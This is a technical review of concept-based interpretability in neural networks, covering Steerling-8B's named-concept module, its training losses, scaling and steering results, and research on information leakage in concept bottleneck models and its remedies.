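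A larger test used 91 relations from FB15K, a collection of facts about real people, places and works. Slot accuracy was 98.7 per cent on training questions but fell to 75.7 per cent on unfamiliar templates and people, where about one question in four activated the wrong slot most strongly. Chance accuracy would be 1.1 per cent. The researchers reported no swap results for these relations, so it is unknown whether the slots can control answers at that scale.

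## Pretraining a language model with named concepts

AlignSAE and G-SAE leave the language model unchanged and learn slots for an existing latent space. Another option is to build the named concepts into the model so that its predictions pass through them. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds a concept layer to pretrained models. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B with its concepts built in from the start.

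### Adding a concept layer to an existing model

For text classification, Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, which gave 208 concepts for film reviews and 476 for encyclopedia entries. To label the training texts efficiently, they used a sentence-embedding model to turn each text and concept into a vector, and took the dot product of the two vectors as the concept's score for that text. They then added a layer with one unit per concept to a pretrained language model and trained both to reproduce the scores. Finally, they trained a linear layer to predict the class from the units' positive values, with a penalty that kept most of its weights at zero.

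The raw scores contained mistakes, so the researchers corrected them using the class labels. They set a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT had listed that concept under a class other than the text's true class. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with RoBERTa, a small language model, as the base.

| Model | Film reviews | Business reviews | News | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
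| Concept layer, raw scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Concept layer, corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

The correction closes the gap with the ordinary model, but it also makes the concept labels reveal each text's class, because only concepts listed for that class can have nonzero scores. Suppose "slow service" is on the list for negative reviews. A positive review that complains of slow service gets a zero for that concept, so the unit learns something closer to "slow service in a negative review". The second row is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts are enough for the task. The first row, which is 1 to 5 points below the ordinary model, is a better guide.

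Sun and colleagues also built versions that generate text, including a chatbot that detects toxic requests and lets a user control its replies. These models need only the concepts relevant to one task, but a general-purpose language model needs a list of concepts that covers almost any text. Steerling-8B uses the Atlas library for this.

### Rebuilding the hidden state from concepts

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published a technical report on it in June. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by predicting tokens hidden behind a mask. Most language models write one token at a time from left to right, but Steerling-8B writes in blocks of 64 tokens, starting with every position masked and filling them in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept often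 spans several words, and partly because the mask gives the model a learned way to represent a missing word. The concept module doesn't depend on diffusion, and they also tested it in ordinary left-to-right models.

The module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. At each position it takes the hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and computes

k = σ(f(h)) and u = σ(g(h))

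k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ and û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ

ε = h − k̂ − û

Here f and g are small networks, and σ squeezes each of their outputs into the range from 0 to 1. The list k has a slot for each of the 33,732 named concepts. The list u has 101,196 more slots, which have no labels, for whatever else the model finds useful. The residual ε is the part of h that neither list accounts for. The output layer receives the sum

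h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

A named concept therefore has both a scalar activation kᵢ, which indicates how strongly it is present, and a learned direction Kᵢ, which determines how it affects the output. The network f determines kᵢ, and its parameters are separate from Kᵢ, so a slot could in principle detect one thing and promote another.

The hidden state has only 4,096 dimensions for almost 135,000 directions, so most of the directions must overlap. Madsen and colleagues write that this design avoids superposition because each concept has its own embedding, but that is true only of the slots.

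The output layer is linear. If W_y is its weight vector for token y, the token's score (its logit) is

ℓ_y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

and the first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. An example with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose h = (2, 1) and the token "goal" has the weight vector (2, 1), so its score is 5.

| Part | Activation | Direction | Vector added | Contribution to "goal" |
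|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Football" | 0.9 | (1, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.45) | 2.25 |
| "Banking" | 0.1 | (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.10 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.5 | (1.6, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.80 |
| Residual | | | (0.4, 0.25) | 1.05 |
| Total | | | (2, 1) | 5.00 |

Setting "football" to zero and leaving the other rows unchanged would reduce the score to exactly 2.75. A probe or separately trained explanation cannot guarantee an exact prediction like this.

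### What an exact split can explain

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training slots to match labels might make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The formula doesn't rule this out, even though every concept is a term in the score, because the split is exact for any activations and directions. If f had failed to detect the football and set its slot to 0, the residual would have grown to (1.3, 0.7), its contribution would have risen to 3.30, and the total would still have been 5.

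Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix that h̄ is identical to h when the residual is included, so everything in Steerling-8B's hidden state still reaches its output layer. The module is therefore not a bottleneck like those in the earlier image models, whose label predictors received only the concept values. It divides the hidden state, and this division is informative only if training has made the slots and directions match their names.

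To encourage this, the researchers randomly zeroed part of the residual during training, at a rate of 10 per cent and later 30 per cent, so that the model could not fully rely on it. They also tried removing the residual from a model whose backbone (the transformer without the concept module) had 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fell from about 36 to 31 per cent, and the loss on new text was much worse throughout, so they kept the residual.

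The split also explains only the last step of the computation. It can show that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not how 32 transformer layers detected that the passage was about football. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

### Training the slots

The Atlas labels apply to whole chunks of text, while the model has an activation for each token. The concept loss bridges the gap by computing the probability that a concept appears in at least one of a chunk's masked positions:

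k_chunk = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

If the activations at three masked tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, k_chunk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78. The loss is the cross-entropy between k_chunk and the chunk's label, averaged over all the named concepts. One high activation is enough to match a positive label, but a negative label requires activations very close to zero at every masked token, because 75 tokens at 0.01 each already give a k_chunk of 0.53. Although the Atlas labels are positive-only, the loss treats every unlisted concept as absent.

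Two other losses train the unnamed slots. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between û and its target:

‖û − (h − k̂*)‖²

where k̂* is the value k̂ would have if every named activation matched its label. This teaches the unnamed slots to supply what the true named concepts leave out. The independence loss discourages them from duplicating the named ones. Like AlignSAE's decorrelation loss, it penalises squared covariances, here between the coordinates of k̂ and those of û:

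‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1))

The rows of Φ and Ψ are the centred values of k̂ and û at the M masked positions, and d is the width of the hidden state. These two losses update only the network for the unnamed slots, so they can't distort the named slots. Training minimises the sum of the ordinary language-modelling loss and all three concept losses, with equal weights.

Early in training, f's predictions are unreliable. Letting the language-modelling loss adjust them freely could also cause leakage, as joint training can in concept bottleneck models. The researchers therefore replaced k̂ with k̂* when forming h̄. They did this every time at first, then with a probability that fell to 0.5 by the middle of pretraining. Over a further 150 billion tokens of training, they reduced this probability to zero, because no true labels are available when people use the model.

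The pace of this change strongly affected how well each concept's direction matched its name in a test with the 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. The test compared a floor of 0.5 with a decline to zero during pretraining. Language performance was the same, but a language model rated the match at an average of about 3.7 out of 5 with the higher floor and 2.6 with the decline to zero. This is likely because, with true labels, the language-modelling loss ties each direction to the words that occur alongside its concept, and the loss does less to maintain that association once the model uses its own activations.

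### The cost in loss and benchmark scores

To measure how much the module hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without named concepts. The backbones ranged from about 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters. At each of four compute budgets, they trained several sizes, fitted a curve to the losses and found the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law relating the best loss at each budget to the compute C.

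For left-to-right models, the best loss fell as C^−0.060 without the module and C^−0.070 with it. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. The decline was probably steeper with the module because it handicapped small models more than large ones, not because it gave an advantage. The concept list has the same length at every scale, so the module made up 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models but only about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The researchers expect the long-run slope to be less steep.

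The paper describes the resulting penalty as a small, fixed offset over three orders of magnitude of compute. The small models with concepts span only a factor of 31, from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The range reaches three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times the compute at the top of the small models' range. The sweep is fairly good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow within the range of the small models. It doesn't directly measure the penalty at 8 billion parameters, because the study has no model of that size without the module.

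A fit to the small models' losses, based on model size and amount of data, predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. It gave 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference means that Steerling-8B assigned the correct tokens about 10 per cent less probability, on average, than the fit implied.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8, which puts Steerling-8B about 10 per cent behind in relative terms. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but trailed OLMo 2 7B (67.3). It also scored 10 points below LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model. The models differ in data and training as well as compute, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of naming concepts. The results do show that a model with this design can reach a useful level of ability, at least by the standard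 of open models that were already old when the report appeared.

### How much of the output the named concepts carry

The paper's measure of how far predictions depend on concepts is

(|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y|) / (|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y| + |εᵀW_y|)

averaged over predictions. Madsen and colleagues report 0.876 for Steerling-8B. This is easy to misread as the share that comes from named concepts, but the unnamed ones count too. In the example above, the score for "goal" is 3.95/5, or 0.79, while the named concepts account for only 2.15/5, or 0.43. A model could score 0.876 with almost all of it coming from named concepts, or almost none.

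Other experiments show that the unnamed slots can strongly affect the score. Storing a separate direction for each unnamed concept would take many parameters, so Steerling-8B builds all 101,196 directions by combining 256 shared ones. In the smaller test model, this change alone lowered the score from about 0.90 to 0.80, even though the named slots were the same in both versions. The score fell because the unnamed slots could no longer reconstruct as much of the hidden state.

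The measure also uses absolute values, so it can be high even when the contributions of named and unnamed concepts cancel out. If the named concepts contribute +10 to a token's score, the unnamed ones −10 and the residual +1, the measure is 20/21, or about 0.95, even though the final score is just the residual's +1.

A simple improvement would be to report |k̂ᵀW_y| separately, which none of the paper's four interpretability measures does. That figure would still need support from an intervention, such as removing all the named contributions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text.

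The unnamed slots may still be useful. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports slots for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. But people found and named these slots after training, as they do with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so the slots' contribution to the output is not evidence that naming concepts in advance worked.

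The directions provide better evidence on the names. For a sample of concepts, the researchers listed the tokens whose scores each direction raises most and asked Mistral Small to rate how well those tokens represented the concept. A direction for academic publishers, for example, should raise the scores of tokens such as "ISBN" and "paperback". Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5, between "partially" and "mostly" on the rating scale, which suggests that most directions are at least somewhat related to their names. The test doesn't measure whether the slot turns on in the right passages. Mistral Small also wrote most of the names, so it may miss flaws in them.

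To assess concept detection, the paper relies on the concept loss, which was 0.002. The loss is small mainly because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one chunk. If a chunk had ten labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability of 10/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0027, or about 0.0015 with five labels and a probability of 5/33,732. The loss is therefore weak evidence of how often a slot is right when it turns on. Precision and recall for individual concepts would be more informative, if people first checked a sample of the labels.

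### Whether disentanglement improves with scale

The paper's most surprising claim is that larger models have more disentangled representations. This claim is based on the independence loss, which was generally lower in the larger of the small models. After their last training phase, the small diffusion models had losses of roughly 5 to 20, compared with 1.55 for Steerling-8B.

However, this loss compares the sum of all the named contributions with the sum of all the unnamed ones, not one named concept with another. The loss could still be zero if the "airplane" slot also responded to sky, or if two slots always turned on together. It therefore measures separation between the two groups, which is a much weaker property than disentanglement.

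The loss also detects only linear relationships. Suppose a coordinate of k̂ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a coordinate of û is its square. The first determines the second, but their covariance is zero, so the loss is zero. Madsen and colleagues defend the linear measure by arguing that, because the output layer is linear, only linear overlap would count the same contribution twice. This is a reasonable argument about adding up scores, but it doesn't show that the unnamed slots contain no information about the named concepts.

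The loss also depends on the size of the vectors. Halving every entry of k̂ divides the loss by four without weakening the relationship between k̂ and û. A correlation, which adjusts for size, would rule out the possibility that larger models just have smaller concept vectors.

The trend is less regular than the headline suggests. The researchers first fitted each of their four measures to compute alone, which explained 49 to 75 per cent of the variation among models. Using the numbers of parameters and training tokens as separate predictors raised this to between 62 and 94 per cent. The table compares both sets of predictions for Steerling-8B with the measured values.

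| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between directions and names, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The paper emphasises that independence was better than the fit based on compute alone had predicted. But the fit based on model size and data explained more of the variation among the small diffusion models (94 per cent, against 75 per cent for compute alone), and compared with its prediction the result was about two and a half times too high. Because the two predictions miss in opposite directions, they are poor support for a scaling law.

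The trend also depends on the stage of training. Before the last phase, the independence losses of the small diffusion models were between about 30 and 80, and scale explained 14 per cent of the variation. The last phase reduced the learning rate, switched to the model's own predictions of the named concepts and kept only the most active slots. Afterwards, the losses were 3 to 10 times lower, and scale explained about 80 per cent of the variation. The improvement with scale thus appears only under particular settings, although these are close to those in which people would use the model.

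More training didn't always help either. During Steerling-8B's pretraining, the independence loss stayed low for two thirds of the run, then rose sharply and peaked at around 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to a schedule that masked more and more of the text and to the shift away from true labels. They had seen no sign of it in their small test runs.

The other measures also improved with scale. At a fixed budget, larger models had better concept and independence losses, while models trained on more text had directions that matched their names better. No single split between size and data was best for every measure. The study supports the claim that several training objectives for interpretability become easier to meet in larger models, but it doesn't establish that individual named concepts become purer.

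### Steering with the built-in directions

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, the researchers scale its direction to length 1, giving e, and add γe to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. Some directions affect the output more than others, so they set

γ = τ / max_y (eᵀW_y)

which makes the largest direct effect on any token's score equal to τ for every concept. Because the change passes through later transformer layers, which are nonlinear, the exact split no longer predicts the final result.

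Suppressing a concept by reversing its direction also raised the scores of unrelated tokens whose weight vectors happened to point the opposite way. For example, subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing raised the scores of "problem" and "breakpoints". The solution combines a negative push on the hidden state with a correction to the token scores, so that only the scores of tokens the concept promotes go down.

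They tested steering towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral Small gave each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for the quality of the writing. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is low. For prompting, they put the concept's name and description in front of the text.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
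|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering along the concept directions clearly changed what the model wrote about. But the pretrained model did not respond reliably, and roughly a third of the less common concepts never turned on in their slots, however strongly the researchers steered. They concluded that building a direction into the model doesn't automatically make it a good control, because the model had never been steered during training.

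They therefore included four short steering phases in the further training, using about 400 million individually labeled tokens. One loss rewarded the model for turning on a concept's slot when that concept's direction had been added, and another for giving more probability to words typical of the concept. In a controlled comparison on less data, these phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 and left benchmark results almost unchanged.

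Even after this training, steering did only about as well as prompting had with the pretrained model. Further training may have improved prompting too, so the last row isn't a fair comparison of the methods. The second loss also trains the model to use a concept's typical vocabulary, which could raise the judge's rating even if the text contains little about the concept.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the model, makes the larger claim that controlling concepts can replace thousands of examples in safety training. The steering scores give little support to that claim, because they measure writing about a randomly chosen topic, which is much easier than reliably refusing dangerous requests.

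### Tests from outside the company

Guide Labs designed the measures and ran all the evaluations described so far. Anyone can run the released model and inspect or change its activations, so other researchers could, for example, calculate the share of the output that comes from named concepts alone. They can't easily repeat the scaling study, because Guide Labs did not release the training code.

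*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, suggests a limit on what the slots can do. It examined ways to correct errors in Steerling-8B and in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary language model. In Steerling-8B, the researchers replaced predicted concept activations with values they had chosen. They concluded overall that the several methods they studied could not correct the models' errors, even though the internal representations were nearly perfect.

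These two findings are compatible. If a slot already has the right value, setting it to that value changes nothing, and the error must come from how the model uses the information or from something the slot doesn't represent. The choice of concepts may also have mattered. *Interpretability without actionability* describes the model's 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 8 per cent of the Atlas library falls under medicine. Most of the labels name a passage's topic, and the model can get the topic right but the answer wrong. A fairer test of Steerling-8B would start with errors that people had traced to a wrong concept value, correct that value, and count how many answers changed.

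## Extra information hidden in concept dimensions

A concept unit can predict its concept perfectly and still carry information about something else. This leakage has appeared in several of the models described so far. It undermines both interpreting and correcting the unit, because a reader can't see the extra information and a correction can destroy it.

### Two striped birds

Suppose a bottleneck model must tell two bird species apart from one concept, "striped chest". Half the birds of each species have stripes, so the true concept gives no information about the species. The encoder produces these values:

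| Bird | True value | Encoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| Striped, species A | 1 | 0.97 |
| Striped, species B | 1 | 0.91 |
| Plain, species A | 0 | 0.09 |
| Plain, species B | 0 | 0.03 |

The stripe unit's output is always right when rounded to 0 or 1, and its AUC is 1. But its exact values identify the species, so a label predictor that learns them can be 100 per cent accurate using a concept that should not help distinguish the species. If a user looks at a striped bird of species B and confirms the stripes by setting the unit to 1, the label predictor will wrongly predict species A, because it has learned to associate the highest values with that species.

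Joint training, which minimises L_task + λL_concept, encourages this behaviour. The leaking unit has an average concept loss of 0.062, compared with 0.030 for a unit that always outputs 0.97 or 0.03, but leaking can reduce the task loss from 0.69, the loss of a coin toss, to almost zero. Leaking therefore lowers the joint loss unless λ is above about 22. If the encoder used 0.96 and 0.04 instead of 0.91 and 0.09, λ would have to exceed about 130. A heavier concept loss can thus make the differences that carry the hidden signal smaller without removing the signal.

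Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the learned value and Y the task label. Task leakage means that the learned value tells more about the label than the true value does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Inter-concept leakage means that it tells more about another concept j:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

In the bird example, the left side of the first inequality is 1 bit and the right side is 0. If the outputs had varied with "white throat" instead of the species, the same numbers would indicate inter-concept leakage. The terms on the right account for real correlations between concepts, as the oracle impurity score does.

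### Leakage that nobody rewarded

In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that concept dimensions can carry extra information even when the encoder is trained without seeing the task. Researchers had initially suspected joint training, so training the encoder separately seemed the obvious fix. The task in the 2021 study was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". No image in the training or test data showed a four or a five, so both concepts were always absent and their true values could support only 50 per cent accuracy. The researchers trained the encoder first, froze it, and then trained a label predictor on its probabilities, and the predictor reached 69 per cent accuracy.

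A concept dimension can hold extra information because a classifier's probability depends on how far an input lies from its decision boundary, and so carries information about where the input sits among the others. The "four" unit had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage in concepts defined by random planes through the space of pixels, and the advantage of exact probabilities over binary values grew as they used more of these concepts.

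How much extra information the concept dimensions carry depends on incidental design choices. In another of their tests, on synthetic data, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5 per cent accuracy. The encoder's outputs predicted it with 95.9 per cent accuracy when unbounded and 89.5 per cent when a sigmoid limited them to between 0 and 1. High task accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the chosen concepts matter for the task.

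A natural way to handle the extra information is to add an unnamed unit for it. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent concepts, each present half the time, and a label that was positive when at least two were present. They named only two of the concepts. The true values of those two predicted the label with an AUC of 0.875, but a jointly trained bottleneck with two units reached 0.999, and each unit predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unnamed unit did not reliably help. The added unit didn't consistently learn the missing concept, and in some runs it picked up information about the named ones.

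Information about other concepts leaked into whitened axes too. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that these axes were misleading about which concepts mattered most for the label.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the inequalities into scores. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

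The bird example scores 1, the maximum. Their inter-concept score compares pairs of learned values:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

Because both values in the first term are learned, this score also rises when two units record the same irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the background.

To check for extra information, the researchers corrected every concept in a model and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. Ordinary accuracy is no substitute for this check. Two models that classified images of simple 3D shapes both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the task. After full correction, one lost no accuracy by this measure, while the other, trained with a tenth of the weight on the concept loss, lost 67 percentage points.

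Across eight datasets, the task leakage score's correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation for the oracle impurity score described earlier ranged from −0.06 to 0.82 and was lower on every dataset. Oracle impurity also varied a lot between repeated evaluations of the same model. Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores systematically beat oracle impurity, but their figures support this only for task leakage, since the inter-concept score had a slightly lower correlation than oracle impurity on three of the eight datasets.

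They then used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage fell as the weight on the concept loss rose, but it levelled off above zero, and at very high weights training sometimes failed or leakage rose again. Passing unbounded logits to the label predictor leaked more than passing probabilities. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear label predictor for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9, because the encoder then had to do some of the label predictor's computation.

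CTL can miss leakage because it subtracts one quantity of information from another. Suppose two fair coins, C and D, together determine which of four labels is correct, and only C has a named unit. If that unit records D instead, it gives 1 bit of information about the label, as C would, so its CTL is 0. Poor concept accuracy would reveal this extreme case, but in less obvious cases, errors in detecting the concept can partly cancel out leaked information.

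Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid the problem by asking what the learned values add once all the true ones are known:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

This gives 1 bit for the unit that records D. The estimate comes from comparing the losses of two classifiers, one trained to predict the label from the true concepts and the other from the true and learned values together. The measure excludes most inter-concept leakage by design, because information about other concepts adds nothing once the true concepts are known.

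They tested the estimate on artificial data in which they controlled how many input features leaked into the concept values. The estimate fell as they reduced the leakage in nearly every setting, and boosted decision trees gave the steadiest results. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity and probably means that the classifier with more inputs had fitted noise. The tests confirm that the estimate changes in the right direction, but not that its size in bits is correct.

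Neither approach transfers easily to concept embedding models, which use a vector for each concept, because mutual information estimates depend on the number of dimensions. Parisini and colleagues therefore compared these models only with one another. Giving the concept loss more weight made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the others. On some datasets, they also found "alignment leakage". Because these models see corrected concepts during training, the network can do well by putting more information about the label into whichever vector, "present" or "absent", matches the truth. A correct intervention then gives the network a hint about the label as well as the concept, so a concept embedding model can respond very well to corrections and still leak heavily.

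### Four architectures under the same test

Skirzyński and colleagues devised a test of whether a model depends on leaked information. They round the model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1 and feed them back as if a user had supplied them. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so any fall in accuracy must come from losing the exact values.

They applied it to the robot task with a standard bottleneck, a concept embedding model, ProbCBM and ECBM. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, and ECBM learns concept detection and label prediction jointly from one encoding of the image. When CLIP or another automated method supplied the concepts, feeding back a model's own answers reduced accuracy about as much as supplying the true values did. The next table shows accuracy with CLIP's labels when the researchers supplied true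 values.

| Model | No corrections (%) | At most one concept corrected (%) | All uncertain concepts corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 71.9 | 60.8 | 53.6 |
| Concept embedding model | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| ProbCBM | 82.1 | 81.8 | 73.8 |
| ECBM | 83.8 | 66.2 | 72.9 |

The concept embedding model's steady accuracy is not evidence of purity, because the test corrected this model's concepts for only about 5 per cent of robots. The test corrects a concept only when doing so seems likely to change the prediction.

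ECBM's sudden drop has a different cause. Until someone intervenes, the model predicts the label directly from its encoding of the image, without having to go through the concept outputs. Because those outputs don't need to carry extra information, a leakage score computed from them could be close to zero even when the prediction relies almost entirely on information outside the concepts. A leakage measure therefore has to cover everything the label predictor receives.

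Almudévar and colleagues left some factors of each image off the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about those factors the underlying representations removed, beyond what the true concepts would. On Shapes3D, ECBM removed 47.1 per cent, compared with 45.5 per cent for an ordinary network and 18.1 per cent for a standard bottleneck. The standard bottleneck also removed 20.6 per cent of the uncertainty about an object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. As in the digit experiment, it kept this information even though training did not reward keeping it.

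### What the remedies cost

A hard bottleneck would represent the two striped birds identically, but with the loss of accuracy described earlier. Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with binary values as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even binary versions of their random concepts predicted odd and even digits better than expected. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the binary values in that experiment seem to have been the concepts' true labels, and information in a true label isn't leakage under the inequalities above. But rounding doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks, because if a detector mistakes shadows for stripes only on species A, its errors still reveal the species.

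Independent training instead trains the label predictor f on true concept values of exactly 0 and 1, so f cannot learn that 0.97 means one species and 0.91 the other. The extra information may remain in the units, where a probe could find it, but f is not trained to use it. This lowers accuracy whenever the concept list is incomplete. Sequential training lacks this protection because f learns from the encoder's own outputs, as it did in the digit experiment.

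An information-bottleneck penalty tries to clean the units themselves. The ordinary concept loss requires a unit to contain its concept but doesn't forbid anything else. Almudévar and colleagues add a term that pulls the unit's value zⱼ(x) towards a fixed target tⱼ, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent:

(γ/2) Σⱼ (zⱼ(x) − tⱼ)²

The method now penalizes any difference in a unit's value between two images with the same concept value. It also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit, which makes the remaining differences harder to detect. In the bird example, 0.97 and 0.91 correspond to logits of about 3.5 and 2.3, so with this noise the best guess at a striped bird's species would be wrong 28 per cent of the time.

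The table shows how much uncertainty about omitted task-relevant factors was removed, followed by task accuracy, both in per cent. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of everyday objects and animals.

| Model | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
| Standard bottleneck | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Light penalty | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
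| Medium penalty | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 |
| Heavy penalty | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

On Shapes3D, the penalty reduced the extra information, but accuracy collapsed. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop is not a fault, because it shows how little the listed concepts could support. That is reasonable for someone who wants an honest explanation, but less helpful to someone who needs the right answer. With the light penalty, only 2.5 per cent of the extra information remained by this measure, yet the model still had perfect accuracy, so a model with a low score can still contain enough hidden information to solve the task.

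On CIFAR-10, even the heavy penalty removed very little. The concept detectors were only about 85 per cent accurate, and their errors may have carried information as the shadows did. The penalty also needs tuning, and real data has no labels for the omitted factors. The researchers suggest using oracle impurity instead, since it tracked the leftover information on all five of their datasets. However, it did poorly in the tests by Parisini and colleagues, who checked it against something different.

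Another remedy is to reject unfamiliar inputs. GlanceNets, which Marconato, Passerini and Teso introduced in 2022, combine a variational autoencoder with concept labels and reject inputs that look unlike the training data. This suits cases like the digit experiment, where a model trained only on fours and fives should not give concept values for a seven. However, rejected inputs get no answer, and rejection does not help with the two striped birds, because both resemble the training data.

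Looking for the cause before training the full model often takes less effort. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors, from linear to complex, on the true concept values. If only the complex ones do well, a linear label predictor will encourage leakage. If none does well, the concept list is probably incomplete, and the remedy is to label more concepts. When that isn't possible, they conclude that the task is not suited to a concept-based model.

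### Whether some leakage is benign

Espinosa Zarlenga, in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, rejects that conclusion. Concept lists for real tasks are nearly always incomplete, so I(Y; X | C), the information the input has about the label beyond the concepts, is well above zero. An accurate model has to carry that information somewhere, so Espinosa Zarlenga argues for controlling where it goes.

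The paper calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone, and two conditions hold:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

R stands for all the residuals, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. The first condition requires the residuals to contain all the information about the label that the concepts lack. The second requires the concept part to add as much information about the label as the true concept would. If the residual also encoded "striped chest", the concept part would add nothing and the second condition would fail.

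The proposed objective is the task loss with every concept set to its true value, which is the third loss in the hybrid model described earlier. A short derivation shows what it does. For a given encoder, the lowest loss that any label predictor can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), so reducing the loss means increasing I(Y; R | C), which is the first condition. The proof assumes that interventions already affect only the concept part. The objective doesn't directly enforce the second condition, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that networks meet it anyway because they tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the unit that always holds its true value is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

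One experiment gives this idea some support. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary bird classifier, picked 22 units near its output, and added the new loss with those units set to the true values of 22 concepts. Although no loss trained the units to predict the concepts, they learned to do so with an average AUC of 0.81, and setting them by hand improved the classifier's predictions. The tendency is real but weak, since the hybrid model, which did have a concept loss, reached an AUC of 0.94.

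The paper's main evidence that leaky models remain interpretable is that they respond properly to corrections. This is a poor test for concept embedding models, because alignment leakage can produce the same result. The hybrid provides better evidence, because correcting one of its concepts changes a single number and leaves the unnamed units as they were, so the correction can't add hidden information about the label.

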